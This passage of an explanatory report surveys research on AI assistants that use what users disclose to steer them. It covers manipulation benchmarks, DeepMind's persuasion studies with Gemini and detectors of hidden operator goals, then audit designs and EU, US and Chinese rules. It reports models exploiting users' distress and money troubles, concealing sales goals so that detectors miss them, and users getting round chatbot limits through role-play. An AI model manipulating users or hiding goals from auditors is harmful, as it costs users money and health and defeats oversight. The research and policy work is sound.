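The scores should be read with caution. Yue and colleagues told the simulated user that it had a 30% to 60% chance of wavering whenever the assistant hit one of its weaknesses. They found that simulated users resisted less when assistants manipulated more (a correlation of −0.89), but these instructions partly guaranteed that result, and the same judge rated both manipulation and resistance. They also told the judge to count even one extra sympathetic sentence and not to give zeros lightly. On 1,680 conversations that people also rated, the judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.46 after the researchers adjusted for each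 rater's habits, which accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in people's ratings.

Every assistant in *CogManip* received the list of weaknesses, so the test can rank models but cannot show how much of the manipulation depended on knowing the user.

### Changing one fact at a time

To find out whether an assistant is using what it knows about users to steer them, an evaluator has to change what the assistant knows and keep everything else the same. Suppose an assistant recommends an expensive loan to 40 out of 100 anxious users. It may be exploiting their anxiety, but it may also recommend that loan to 40% of all users, or the anxious users may have asked for larger sums. To separate these explanations, the evaluator has to ask the same questions with the signs of anxiety removed and compare the recommendations.

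Jiang and colleagues' paired messages follow this method. Both versions of a message contain a personal remark of similar length, so the comparison also controls for any general effect of sharing something personal. The evaluator has to send each version many times, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

Matched controls are harder to build for stored profiles. Jain and colleagues found that even another person's conversations could make a model more sycophantic, so an evaluator who compares a full memory with an empty one may be measuring the effect of extra text. A fairer control is a memory of the same length with one fact changed.

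A matched test cannot perfectly isolate one fact about a user, however. A remark about being short of money may also lead a model to infer things about the user's job or education, and those inferences may affect its advice. The test therefore measures the combined effect of the remark and everything the model infers from it, and the user receives the same advice whichever of these caused it.

### When a changed answer is good advice

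A matched test can show that a fact changed the advice, but the change may be an improvement. For example, three shop assistants might all recommend ibuprofen for a headache. The customer then mentions a stomach ulcer, which ibuprofen can make worse. The first assistant switches to paracetamol, and the second switches to an expensive "stomach-friendly" remedy that the shop wants to sell. The third keeps recommending ibuprofen.

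A test that counted only changed answers would give the first two assistants the same score. It would give the third a perfect score for ignoring personal information, even though that assistant is the most dangerous. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) treats failure to use remembered health information as a safety problem. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) tests whether a model can decide when and how to use a remembered preference, not just whether it uses one.

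An evaluator therefore needs some standard for the right answer. One option is to ask users. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) uses people's preferences between replies to learn how memory should shape an answer. This works for irrelevant or intrusive details because people can see them. It is less reliable for steering, because most people whom Sabour and colleagues exposed to an assistant with a harmful hidden goal still found it helpful.

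Jiang and colleagues used the advice each model gave without a goal as the standard, so they did not have to ask anyone. This standard is precise and easy to obtain, but it measures departure from the model's usual advice, which could itself be bad. If a model had learned in training to favour expensive products, its baseline would be skewed and the test would not detect it.

### How often a model tries, and how often it succeeds

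Tests on models alone cannot show whether people follow a model's advice. The Google DeepMind framework, which Akbulut and colleagues published in March 2026, separately measures propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy, which is how far people's beliefs or choices then change. The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies on finance, health and public policy, with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Google included some of the results in the model's documentation.

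Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, then spent at least five turns discussing the subject with Gemini. In finance, they divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in local currency, between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they compared two invented supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects. In policy, they considered a national issue such as facial recognition by the police. The researchers randomly chose which side Gemini argued for.

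Gemini had a hidden goal in both conversation groups. With "explicit steering", its instructions were to use particular manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. With "non-explicit steering", its instructions included the goal but not those tactics, and prohibited deceiving anyone or inventing information. A control group had no AI and turned over cards with short, one-sided written arguments, so the results compare persuasive conversation with persuasive text.

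The table shows what share of the people who began on the other side switched to the promoted one, and the share who then committed some of a cash bonus.

| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Finance: committed money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
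| Policy: committed money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Health: committed money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini was most effective in finance, where it also measurably changed what people did with money. The differences in donations and supplement purchases could be due to chance. Even in finance, people staked the bonus on the split they had chosen themselves, so the result may reflect confidence in their choice more than obedience to the model.

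These comparisons depend heavily on the choice of control group. Among people who were neutral or already leaned towards the promoted side, 49% moved much further that way after explicit steering on finance, and 59% did so on health. But the odds ratios relative to the control groups are 4.76 for finance and 1.04 for health, because the finance control cards strengthened the views of 17% of readers, while the health control cards, presented as reviews from a focus group, strengthened those of 58%. A reader who saw only the odds ratios might wrongly conclude that people hardly respond to AI advice about health.

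Results also varied by country. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States. In health and policy, those in India were more willing to commit themselves or their money, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. A company that tested its assistant only on Americans could therefore misjudge its effects elsewhere.

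### Why attempts do not predict effects

Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity by having a language model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of Gemini's replies with explicit steering and in 8.8% with non-explicit steering. Despite this difference, the two groups' outcomes on policy did not differ significantly.

Individual tactics were no better a guide. People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it cast doubt on their sources of information or blamed a group of people. No tactic was significantly linked to what people did afterwards. These are correlations, and the tactics may partly have been a response to the person. For example, Gemini might have turned to fear when somebody was already resisting.

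Manipulation does sometimes have an added effect. In health, explicit steering brought significantly more people over to the promoted side than non-explicit steering did. In finance, it strengthened more people's existing views. The researchers counted tactics only in policy conversations, so nobody knows how the rates compared in health and finance. They found that propensity does not consistently predict efficacy, so one cannot be used as a substitute for the other.

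The counts are also approximate. The judge model was right 95% of the time on clear examples labelled by experts, but it agreed with human labellers only 57% of the time on a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. On a scale where 0 is chance, experts' agreement with the judge was only 0.15, slightly higher than their agreement with the lay labellers, which was below 0. If people cannot agree on whether a borderline sentence is manipulative, a judge model's measured rate of manipulation for such sentences has no firm meaning.

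Akbulut and colleagues also repeated the policy conversations with simulated users. The share of replies containing a tactic was 64.5% with explicit steering and 22.3% without, at least double the rates with real people. The researchers think real and simulated people probably behave differently in conversation, which is another reason for caution about *CogManip*. But simulation also let them give Gemini more hostile instructions than would have been acceptable with volunteers.

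All this measures manipulation by an assistant that knows very little about the person. The researchers leave highly personalised manipulation of vulnerable people to future work. Their framework could cover it, because an evaluator could give Gemini a profile of the user in some conversations and withhold it in others, as Shen and colleagues did at MIT.

### What an outsider can find in a conversation

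Regulators and consumer groups might have a complainant's transcript, or chats that a browser extension recorded with the user's permission, but they usually have neither the model nor volunteers for an experiment. Jiang and colleagues used the replies from their own experiment to test how much an outsider could detect from such transcripts.

The researchers trained small language models to distinguish ordinary sales talk from replies that used what a customer had disclosed about their situation to push an option. All the training examples came from open models with a plainly stated goal. They then tested the detectors on decisions that had not appeared in training, including replies from GPT and Gemini models. Half the test replies were exploitative, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

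The best detector was right 79% of the time when given only the reply, and 83% when also given the customer's message. General-purpose models without such training averaged at most 62% on the same task. An agency that pasted complaints into a chatbot and asked whether they were manipulative would learn little of use.

The detectors relied on more than stock phrases. Rewording the replies and banning giveaways such as "since you" and "you mentioned" reduced their performance only slightly. They did just as well when a privacy rule forbade the assistant from repeating personal details. They had more trouble with kinds of weakness that were not in their training data. A detector trained on three of the four situations, which included anxiety and lack of money, did noticeably worse on the fourth, so someone who disclosed a bereavement or an addiction might well get less protection.

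The detectors also made more mistakes about vulnerable customers. In the open models' replies, the best detector missed 29% of exploitative pushes aimed at people short of money, compared with 10% of those aimed at people with plenty. Jiang and colleagues suggest this may be because sympathetic and exploitative replies both mention the customer's trouble. They recommend flagging replies to such customers more readily or having a person review them.

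One test suggests that a detector needs to see what the assistant knew about the user as well as its reply, which could be awkward when that knowledge is stored in memory. The researchers paired each reply with the opposite message from the customer, and kept the cases where this changed whether the reply was exploitative. The same replies therefore appeared in both the exploitative and non-exploitative cases, so a detector that read only the reply could do no better than chance. A detector that read both the message and the reply was right 96% of the time. Many of the rearranged conversations were unnatural, but the result was similar for the natural ones.

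Exploitation thus depends on both what an assistant writes and what it knows about the person. In this experiment, the relevant fact was always in the customer's message. If the fact comes from a chat three months earlier or from a mailbox, an auditor reading today's transcript may not have the information about the person that the detector needs.

### Tracing a push back to the operator

To establish who is responsible for an exploitative reply, an auditor also needs to know whether an operator had set a goal, because models sometimes push their less favoured option without any instruction. Jiang and colleagues trained a separate detector for this purpose.

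They report its performance as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the detector gives a higher suspicion score to a reply from an assistant with a goal than to a reply from an assistant without one. Random guessing gets 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%. The figures below are for GPT and Gemini models, none of which contributed training examples.

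| Training examples | Test: plain goal | Test: hidden goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain goals only | 93.7% | 53.3% |
| Four kinds of instruction, including hidden goals | 92.0% | 84.3% |

When the operator told the assistant to hide its goal, a detector trained on plain goals did little better than chance. Two people judging 50 such replies were right 56% and 66% of the time. But the other detector, which looks for exploitation, worked about as well on hidden goals as on plain ones, with an AUROC of about 90%. The instruction to sound neutral evidently removed the signs of a sales goal but left the use of the customer's troubles visible.

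Training on varied examples restored most of the detector's lost performance, but only when the examples included some form of concealment. A mixture of the other instructions, none of which asked the assistant to hide anything, left the detector at about 60% on the open models. A mixture that included two disguises, writing like a caring friend and giving only plain facts, brought it to about 82% on a disguise it had not seen. A detector can therefore generalise to some extent, but an operator who invented a new disguise would still have an advantage until auditors collected examples of it.

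### How many alarms would be false

A detector's accuracy on a balanced test overstates how well it would perform in use, where most replies are probably harmless. In a simplified example, a detector screens 10,000 replies and correctly classifies 83% of the exploitative ones and 83% of the rest.

| | If 9.1% are exploitative | If 1% are exploitative |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitative replies | 910 | 100 |
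| Correct flags | 755 | 83 |
| False flags | 1,545 | 1,683 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 33% | 5% |

About a third of the flags are correct in the first case, and about one in twenty in the second. The detector is equally good in both, but the second case has far more innocent replies that it can wrongly flag.

The 9.1% comes from the experiment by Jiang and colleagues and is the share of open models' replies that were exploitative pushes when the models had no goal or a plain one. The 83% comes from the balanced test of pushes. To screen every reply, the researchers trained separate detectors and set a stricter threshold for flagging one. Between 63% and 65% of the flags were correct, and the detectors caught about two thirds of the exploitative replies. If only 1% of replies were exploitative and the detectors kept the same error rates, roughly one flag in six or seven would be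 correct. Nobody knows what share of replies in commercial chats is exploitative.

A flag of this quality can justify a closer look at a conversation but not a fine. Detectors could be more useful for comparing companies. The imaginary 83% detector would flag about 18% of replies from a company whose true rate was 1%, and 23% from one whose rate was 9.1%. Across thousands of conversations that gap would be clear, even though most individual flags would be wrong. The comparison would be fair only if both companies' customers asked about similar things, since a debt adviser has innocent reasons to mention money troubles more often than an airline does.

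### Whether the scores track what happens to people

A correct flag shows that an assistant tried to exploit someone, but the attempt may have had no effect. Shen and colleagues tested whether existing detectors could identify the attempts that did have an effect. They had GPT-4o assess all 1,035 conversations in their PUPPET experiment, using prompts that four earlier research projects had used to identify deception, manipulation or persuasive tactics. They then compared the resulting nine scores with how much each participant's belief had changed.

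The highest correlation was 0.137, for a rating of how persuasive the conversation was overall. The other eight were between −0.05 and 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. By these measures, a conversation that looked highly manipulative was no more likely than any other to have changed someone's mind.

This test was somewhat harsh because the researchers compared the detectors' output with the size of each change in belief, regardless of direction, and included people whose assistant had no goal. Shen and colleagues point out that spotting manipulative language is a legitimate task in itself, and that a detector can do it well without predicting how anyone will react. But the result agrees with DeepMind's finding about propensity and efficacy, which came from a different model and different subjects.

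Shen and colleagues then gave four models each conversation and the participant's starting belief, and had them predict the final rating directly. The predictions correlated with the real changes at between 0.38 and 0.46, far better than the detectors did. Some of that success may come from the starting belief, because someone who begins at 95 out of 100 has little room to rise.

The predictions were still too rough to use on individuals. GPT-4o, the best of the four models, had a typical error of about 20 points. Ignoring the conversations and guessing the average change every time would have given an error of about 22. Adding participants' demographics and personality scores clearly improved the predictions of only one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, whose correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.42. For now, the only dependable way to learn whether an assistant changed people's choices is to observe those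 choices.

### An audit of an assistant with memory

Each of these methods leaves out something that matters for an assistant with months of memory and access to a mailbox. An auditor could combine them in four stages, and most of the parts already exist.

In the first stage, the auditor invents people and gives each one two accounts with the assistant. Both accounts contain the same chats, calendar and emails, apart from one fact. One mailbox has a letter about overdue rent, and the other has a letter of the same length confirming that the rent has arrived. The auditor then uses both accounts to ask the assistant the same questions about refunds, phone contracts and loans. Asking 100 questions 20 times from each account produces 4,000 replies per person.

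*Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) provides much of what is needed to test for information leverage. Its benchmark supplies fictional people with simulated histories and runs the assistant's actions in isolated test applications, so no real payments or messages go out. But it is designed to measure how well assistants remember, and it does not give them anything to sell. An auditor testing a commercial product would also need working accounts on the company's own service, filled with invented material.

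The second stage is to write down, before any test begins, what neutral advice would be. Independent advisers could list the acceptable answers for each version of the person. They might decide that the $420 refund is right whether or not the rent is overdue, but that a cheaper phone contract is better only for the person in arrears. A shift to the cheaper contract would then count as good advice, and a shift to the voucher would count against the assistant. If the operator cooperates, the auditor can also remove the sales instructions and repeat the questions, as Jiang and colleagues did. An outsider testing a live product can't do this, so the advisers' list is the only baseline.

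The third stage runs over several sessions. The invented user mentions a worry in the first week and asks for advice in the fifth, by which time the assistant may have summarised or reinterpreted the remark. The auditor then deletes that one memory and asks again. If the advice returns to the baseline, the memory was probably responsible. If it doesn't, the assistant may have stored the information elsewhere.

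*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tests part of this process. Its 1,600 tasks check whether a claim that an assistant accepts in one chat affects its answers in a later chat, where it cannot see the first. In one example, a user insists that throwing belongings away is never right, and the assistant records a preference for keeping everything. In tests of remedies on one model, correcting the stored note worked better than correcting the assistant in conversation. The tasks concern users' own mistaken claims, so a test of leverage would have to add a seller who benefits from the note.

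In the final stage, volunteers whose circumstances resemble the invented ones would discuss a small but real decision with the assistant. The assistant's memory would contain the telling fact for half of them and a harmless fact of the same length for the rest. The auditor would record their choices. DeepMind's framework provides tested procedures for measuring beliefs and commitments of money, and for explaining the deception to participants afterwards. These procedures have not yet been used with private histories.

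The auditor should report the assistant's behaviour and people's responses separately before combining them. Suppose the overdue rent raises the share of conversations with bad advice from 10% to 25%, and that 30 in 100 people who get the bad advice make a worse choice because of it. The letter about the rent would then lead to about 4.5 extra bad choices for every 100 people behind on rent. A second assistant might give bad advice twice as often but persuade almost nobody, and it would look more harmful than the first if the auditor counted only manipulative replies.

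No published audit of a commercial assistant appears to have included all four stages. The first and third need little beyond time and test accounts. The second is harder because advisers will disagree about many personal decisions, and the auditor can score only the ones on which they agree.

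## Which rules would limit the leverage

An audit may show that an assistant gives worse advice to people who are behind on their rent, but the company has to stop only if a rule forbids it. Lawmakers and developers can choose among four broad kinds of rule, each based on a different view of where the danger comes from.

| Remedy | The view behind it | What it would ask of the airline |
|---|---|---|
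| Limit what an assistant may know or reuse | Access to personal information is itself power | Do not keep the remark about money, or do not use it for sales |
| Require loyalty to the user | Divided interests cause the danger | Recommend the option that is better for the customer |
| Label or register goals | Personalisation mostly helps, and informed users can decide for themselves | Tell the customer or a regulator that the assistant promotes vouchers |
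| Prohibit manipulation that does harm | The wrong lies in how the assistant steers people and what they lose | Do not use money worries to push the worse option |

The most detailed new rules are in the Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law on how businesses treat consumers, and add a chapter on digital markets. In early December, the proposal still had to go through the EU's legislative procedure, according to Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states can change it. The act would apply 12 months after entering into force.

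### Limits on keeping and reusing information

The GDPR already restricts how companies reuse personal data. A company may collect personal data only for specified purposes and may not later use the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. For sensitive data, such as facts about health, the company needs explicit consent or another narrow legal ground. National data protection authorities enforce these rules and can fine companies that break them.

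The user who told an assistant about a cardiology appointment, and later got a recommendation for a watch with a heart monitor, might have a complaint under both rules. The information concerned health, and the user had shared it to get help with the appointment. But the company could reply that it had always described its assistant as one that remembers things for every kind of task. The purpose limit restricts a company less when the company describes its purpose broadly.

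Article 12 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban advertisements targeted through profiling that uses data from the GDPR's sensitive categories, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). EU law already bans online platforms from doing this, and the new article would extend the ban to other businesses. Irish law firm William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) reports that the proposal's recitals, which guide how courts read a law, also apply the restriction to product recommendations in natural language. The watch recommendation could therefore fall under the ban even though it looks like ordinary advice.

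Utah has a stricter rule for mental health chatbots. Since May 2025, its law has generally barred their suppliers from using what people type to choose or tailor advertisements.

These rules would do little to protect the airline customer. The GDPR does not class money trouble as sensitive data, and the customer mentioned it in the same message as the question, so the assistant did not have to store or reuse anything. A stricter rule could forbid the assistant to use the remark for sales. But an assistant honestly recommending the refund would rely on the same remark, so a regulator could only separate the two uses by asking whose interests the advice served.

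Limits on the use of personal information can also frustrate the people they protect. Sampson and Bogen report that some chatbots may not draw on a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity, when users ask for recommendations about jobs or housing. Some users who want advice that takes the characteristic into account get round this by asking the chatbot to consider a hypothetical case or to play a professional adviser.

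### Separate memories, summaries and storage at home

Engineers can build some of these limits into the software, for example by keeping separate memories for health, work and shopping and letting each conversation read only one of them. Businesses already do something similar with staff records. Sampson and Bogen give the example of a workplace system in which only the personnel team can look up information about employees. Separate memories would do automatically what Brian Del Rosario did by using several chatbots, but the software would have to decide which memory a question belongs to. A question about whether someone can afford to take sick leave concerns health, work and money at once.

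Another method is to share a summary of the user's data instead of the raw history. *Puda* (Maeda, Asai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records a user's web browsing in a place the user controls, such as their own device or a private cloud. When an outside assistant requests information, the user chooses how much detail to release: the pages they visited with summaries, a set of keywords, or interests from a fixed list of categories.

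The researchers tested this with an assistant that planned holidays. They report that its average score with the categories was 97.2% of its average score with the detailed browsing history. An AI judge rated each travel plan from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the person's preferences, how fresh its ideas were and how well it justified them.

| What the travel planner received | Average score | Share of the top score |
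|---|---|---|
| No personal data | 2.28 | 53% |
| Basic profile, such as age, gender and address | 3.30 | 76% |
| Profile and interest categories | 4.20 | 97% |
| Profile and detailed browsing history | 4.32 | 100% |

By this measure, a planner that knew nothing about the person would keep 53% of the performance, so 97.2% is less impressive than it sounds. Comparing the gains over the basic profile is more informative. The full browsing history raised the score by 1.02 points and the categories raised it by 0.90, so the categories preserved about 88% of the history's benefit, which is still a good result for a much smaller disclosure.

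The test was small and favoured the method in some ways. Eight people in Japan played 20 invented characters and browsed for topics that a holiday planner needs, such as K-pop, golf and hot springs. The same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the plans and judged them, and its scores agreed only moderately with human ratings (correlations of 0.45 to 0.53). Maeda and colleagues also used a cloud model to pick the categories, so the detailed history left the user's control during the test. They expect that small models will soon be able to do this step on the user's device.

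A summary protects people from leverage only if it leaves out the fact that gives the leverage. The fixed list of categories keeps out unexpected details, such as the name of an illness or a small town. But if debt were one of the categories, a lender would need little else to steer the user, and debt might also be what the user most needs to share when asking about money.

### A duty of loyalty, written as a rule for software

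A loyalty rule would let the airline's assistant have information about the customer's limited budget, but would require it to use that information in the customer's interest. Lange's proposal to treat companies as fiduciaries would impose this requirement as a general legal duty. The closest provision in the Digital Fairness Act is Article 26, which covers software that can conclude contracts on a consumer's behalf.

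Under that article, a consumer using such an agent for the first time must choose whether to approve every contract, only certain kinds, or none. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent must disclose this and ask for approval, even if the consumer has chosen to let it act alone. William Fry describes this as a duty of loyalty expressed as a product requirement.

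The rule would put advisers with divided interests at a disadvantage. Suppose an agent places 20 household orders a month and its provider earns a commission on 15 of them. The agent would have to ask its user for approval 15 times, while a rival funded by subscriptions could place all 20 orders without asking. Companies might drop some commissions to avoid these interruptions. But a user who gets 15 requests a month may soon approve them without reading them.

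This duty is weaker than the one Lange proposes. He would require a company to remove a conflict of interest where it can, whereas Article 26 lets the agent's provider keep the commission once the user has clicked to approve. The rule also excludes financial services, so it would not cover an assistant that earned a commission for selling someone a longer loan.

It is unclear whether the article would cover the airline. An assistant that could issue the voucher might be covered, because accepting a voucher in place of a refund is a kind of agreement, but an assistant that only gave advice probably would not be. Lawyers also disagree about whether a seller's own assistant has a conflict of interest when it offers the seller's products. William Fry thinks the text probably covers this. CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* reports that another law firm, Bristows,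 considers the point open and also wonders whether a commission due only after a completed sale, as many shopping commissions are, counts as payment for "proposing" a contract.

Even if the rule did apply, the airline customer would gain only the disclosure. A request for approval would add nothing, because the customer was already making the decision personally.

The proposal also offers little protection when the pressure comes from the other party to a deal. William Fry points out that its ban on manipulative design protects consumers but does not cover merchants who manipulate a consumer's AI agent, for example with instructions hidden on a product page. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists AI agents among the subjects where it is not yet clear whether the proposal protects consumers well.

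### What developers tell their own models

Developers have written rules that come closer to real loyalty. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lets operators limit or adjust Claude's help but not turn Claude against the users it is talking to. Even if an operator instructs it to, Claude should not manipulate users against their interests, for instance by creating false urgency or exploiting their emotions. Claude should also refuse operators' requests to collect users' data without authorisation.

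Under these rules, Claude could tell the airline customer that a voucher was available, but should not use the customer's tight budget as an argument for accepting it. Claude was not among the 15 models Jiang and colleagues tested, so their experiment does not show whether it would follow the rules.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, bars a model from steering users to serve its own agenda, including through psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts. OpenAI published a version with this rule in February 2025. Two months later it released GPT-4.1-mini, which used customers' distress and money troubles against them when Jiang and colleagues gave it an operator's goal. An operator's goal is arguably not the model's own agenda, so the model may not have broken the rule as written. OpenAI's later models mostly resisted such goals, which is better evidence that users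 are protected than the document is.

These documents are voluntary. Each company decides what its rules mean, trains its models to follow them and can revise them when it likes. Outside researchers can test the results, as Jiang and colleagues did, but they can't order changes. The rules could still acquire some legal force in the United States, where companies can face deception charges for false public claims about their products.

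### Labels, and a register of sales goals

If users can judge advice once they know who is behind it, the simplest remedy is to tell them. The airline's assistant could open with a line like "The airline has asked me to recommend vouchers." The Digital Fairness Act would similarly require influencers to mark each paid message as an "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". It defines influencers as traders who use their popularity with an audience, so this duty would not apply to a chatbot on an airline's website.

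Some laws already require chatbots to disclose facts about themselves, but usually not whose goals they serve. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to tell people that they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise think it was human. The law exempts chatbots used only for customer service. The airline customer may have known anyway that the adviser was a machine, but not guessed that it had a sales target.

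A better label might not be enough either, since more than half the readers in the e-book experiment chose a sponsored book despite labels and a warning. Disclosures can also go to someone better placed than the user to act on them. Jiang and colleagues briefly suggest that platforms could require operators to register their commercial goals, but leave the details open. A register would help where their detectors were weakest, which was in telling whether the assistant was hiding a goal set by its operator.

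In the voucher case, the airline would register the goal "recommend vouchers before refunds" with the platform that hosts its assistant. The platform could check this entry against the system prompt, which it already holds. If the customer later complained, an investigator would use a detector, or read the reply, to establish that the assistant had used the customer's money worries to promote the voucher. The register would then show that the airline had asked for vouchers to be recommended first. Jiang and colleagues cite research that found chatbot plug-ins from outside suppliers on more than 10,000 websites, so a register at each large supplier could cover many small businesses.

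An operator that wanted to hide its goal could leave it out of the register or enter a vague one, such as "improve customer satisfaction". It could also run an open model on its own computers, where no platform would see the instructions. A register would also miss goals that no operator wrote down. Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot, for example, learned from ratings to encourage vulnerable users. Registration would help to assign responsibility after a complaint, but an honest operator could still register a harmful goal and pursue it. Preventing that would require a rule that prohibits the conduct.

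### The AI Act's ban, and how much harm it requires

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act contains the most direct prohibitions now in force. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour, or aims to, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that a practice must meet all of the conditions.

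The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The Commission published guidelines on the bans two days later, but the guidelines do not bind courts. Since August 2025, companies that break the bans have faced fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*. National authorities handle most enforcement.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that an authority does not have to prove that anyone meant to manipulate people. That matters because an assistant can learn during training to exploit users without anyone intending it. But the authority does have to show what people would otherwise have decided. A transcript of one conversation cannot show that, so the authority would need something like an experiment with a control group.

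The harm condition excludes many ordinary cases. The airline customer loses $270 if the voucher is worth its face value, which may hurt someone with very little money but would probably not count as significant harm. If 100,000 customers made the same choice, they would lose $27 million in total. Akbulut and colleagues explain that they measured smaller effects than the Act requires because minor harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society.

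Other cases from the experiment by Jiang and colleagues would be more likely to qualify. An assistant that persuaded a waiter to stop his antibiotics early to save money could endanger his health, and his lack of money might count as an economic situation. A customer who was anxious about a decision would find it harder to rely on the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, because it covers age, disability and social or economic situation, not passing anxiety, though the ban on manipulative techniques might still apply.

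### Consumer law asks for less harm

Existing EU consumer law has no significant-harm condition. It covers misleading and aggressive practices before, during and after a transaction, so it can apply to a refund dispute. A court deciding whether a practice is aggressive can consider whether the business knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". The Digital Fairness Act would keep this factor and, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, use the same words in its test of who counts as a vulnerable consumer.

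This wording fits the anxious customers in the experiment, who told the assistant that they could not "think straight". It fits the airline customer less well, because someone who is short of money can still judge that $420 is more than $150. An airline might also argue that it did not know about the customer's situation, since no employee had read the message. A court would have to decide whether a company knows what a customer tells its assistant.

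The Commission had considered a rule aimed more directly at information leverage. Its 2025 consultation named advertising that exploits "personal problems, financial challenges or negative mental states", according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025). The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment still included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but that Article 12 of the proposal omits it. The DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on EU platform rules, recommended another approach, which is to make exploiting "digital vulnerability" a breach of the professional care that businesses owe to consumers.

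Two of the remaining articles might cover parts of the voucher case. Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and courts would have to decide whether that includes the wording of a chatbot's replies. Article 13 would ban personalised pricing that is likely to harm someone the business knows with reasonable certainty to be vulnerable. The airline might break that rule if it offered smaller vouchers to customers who mentioned money trouble, but not if it offered everyone the same voucher and changed only the sales pitch.

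### The United States and China

The United States has no general federal ban on manipulation by AI systems, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. The FTC has long held that a small harm to many people can be substantial, so the $27 million loss could qualify even if a single $270 loss might not. But the airline could argue that its customers could see both figures and could easily have avoided the loss. A charge of deception might work better if the assistant had presented itself as a neutral adviser.

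In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, to explain how they run their companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from users' engagement and what they do with personal information from conversations. The FTC issued the orders for a study and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

China's rules on human-like interaction services, in force since 15 July 2026, address emotional influence more directly. The country's internet regulator published a draft in December 2025 that prohibited providers from manipulating users emotionally or setting "emotional traps" that lead them to make unreasonable decisions. These prohibitions applied even without significant harm. However, the draft covered only services that imitate a human personality and interact with people emotionally. It would likely cover a companion chatbot that used someone's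 loneliness to sell them a subscription, but probably not an airline's refund assistant.

### Thresholds for the most capable models

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a section on manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, a voluntary policy on severe risks from its most capable models. A model reaches the policy's threshold for harmful manipulation if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably lead to severe harm on a large scale. Google runs the tests and decides whether a model has reached the threshold.

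A threshold like this could prompt extra safeguards for a model capable of swaying an election or causing a financial panic. It doesn't help the airline customer, because even a weak model can recommend a voucher, and the money at stake is far below anything the framework is meant to cover.

### Getting hold of the instructions

Everyday cases depend largely on whether investigators can see what the operator asked for. Article 34 of the Digital Fairness Act would let courts and authorities order a business to disclose evidence about how an online practice works, subject to protection for trade secrets. An authority that received several complaints about vouchers could ask the airline for its system prompt. Unlike a register, such an order would not require the airline to have declared its goal in advance, but someone would first have to be suspicious enough to ask.

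A dispute over one airline's refunds would usually go to a national authority. According to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026), the Commission would handle only cases that harm consumers in at least two-thirds of member states with two-thirds of the EU's population. It could fine a company in such a case up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Consumers, consumer organisations and competitors could also sue. Few people would go to court over $270, and most would not know that the assistant had steered them, so an organisation that collected transcripts from many customers would have a better chance of bringing a case.
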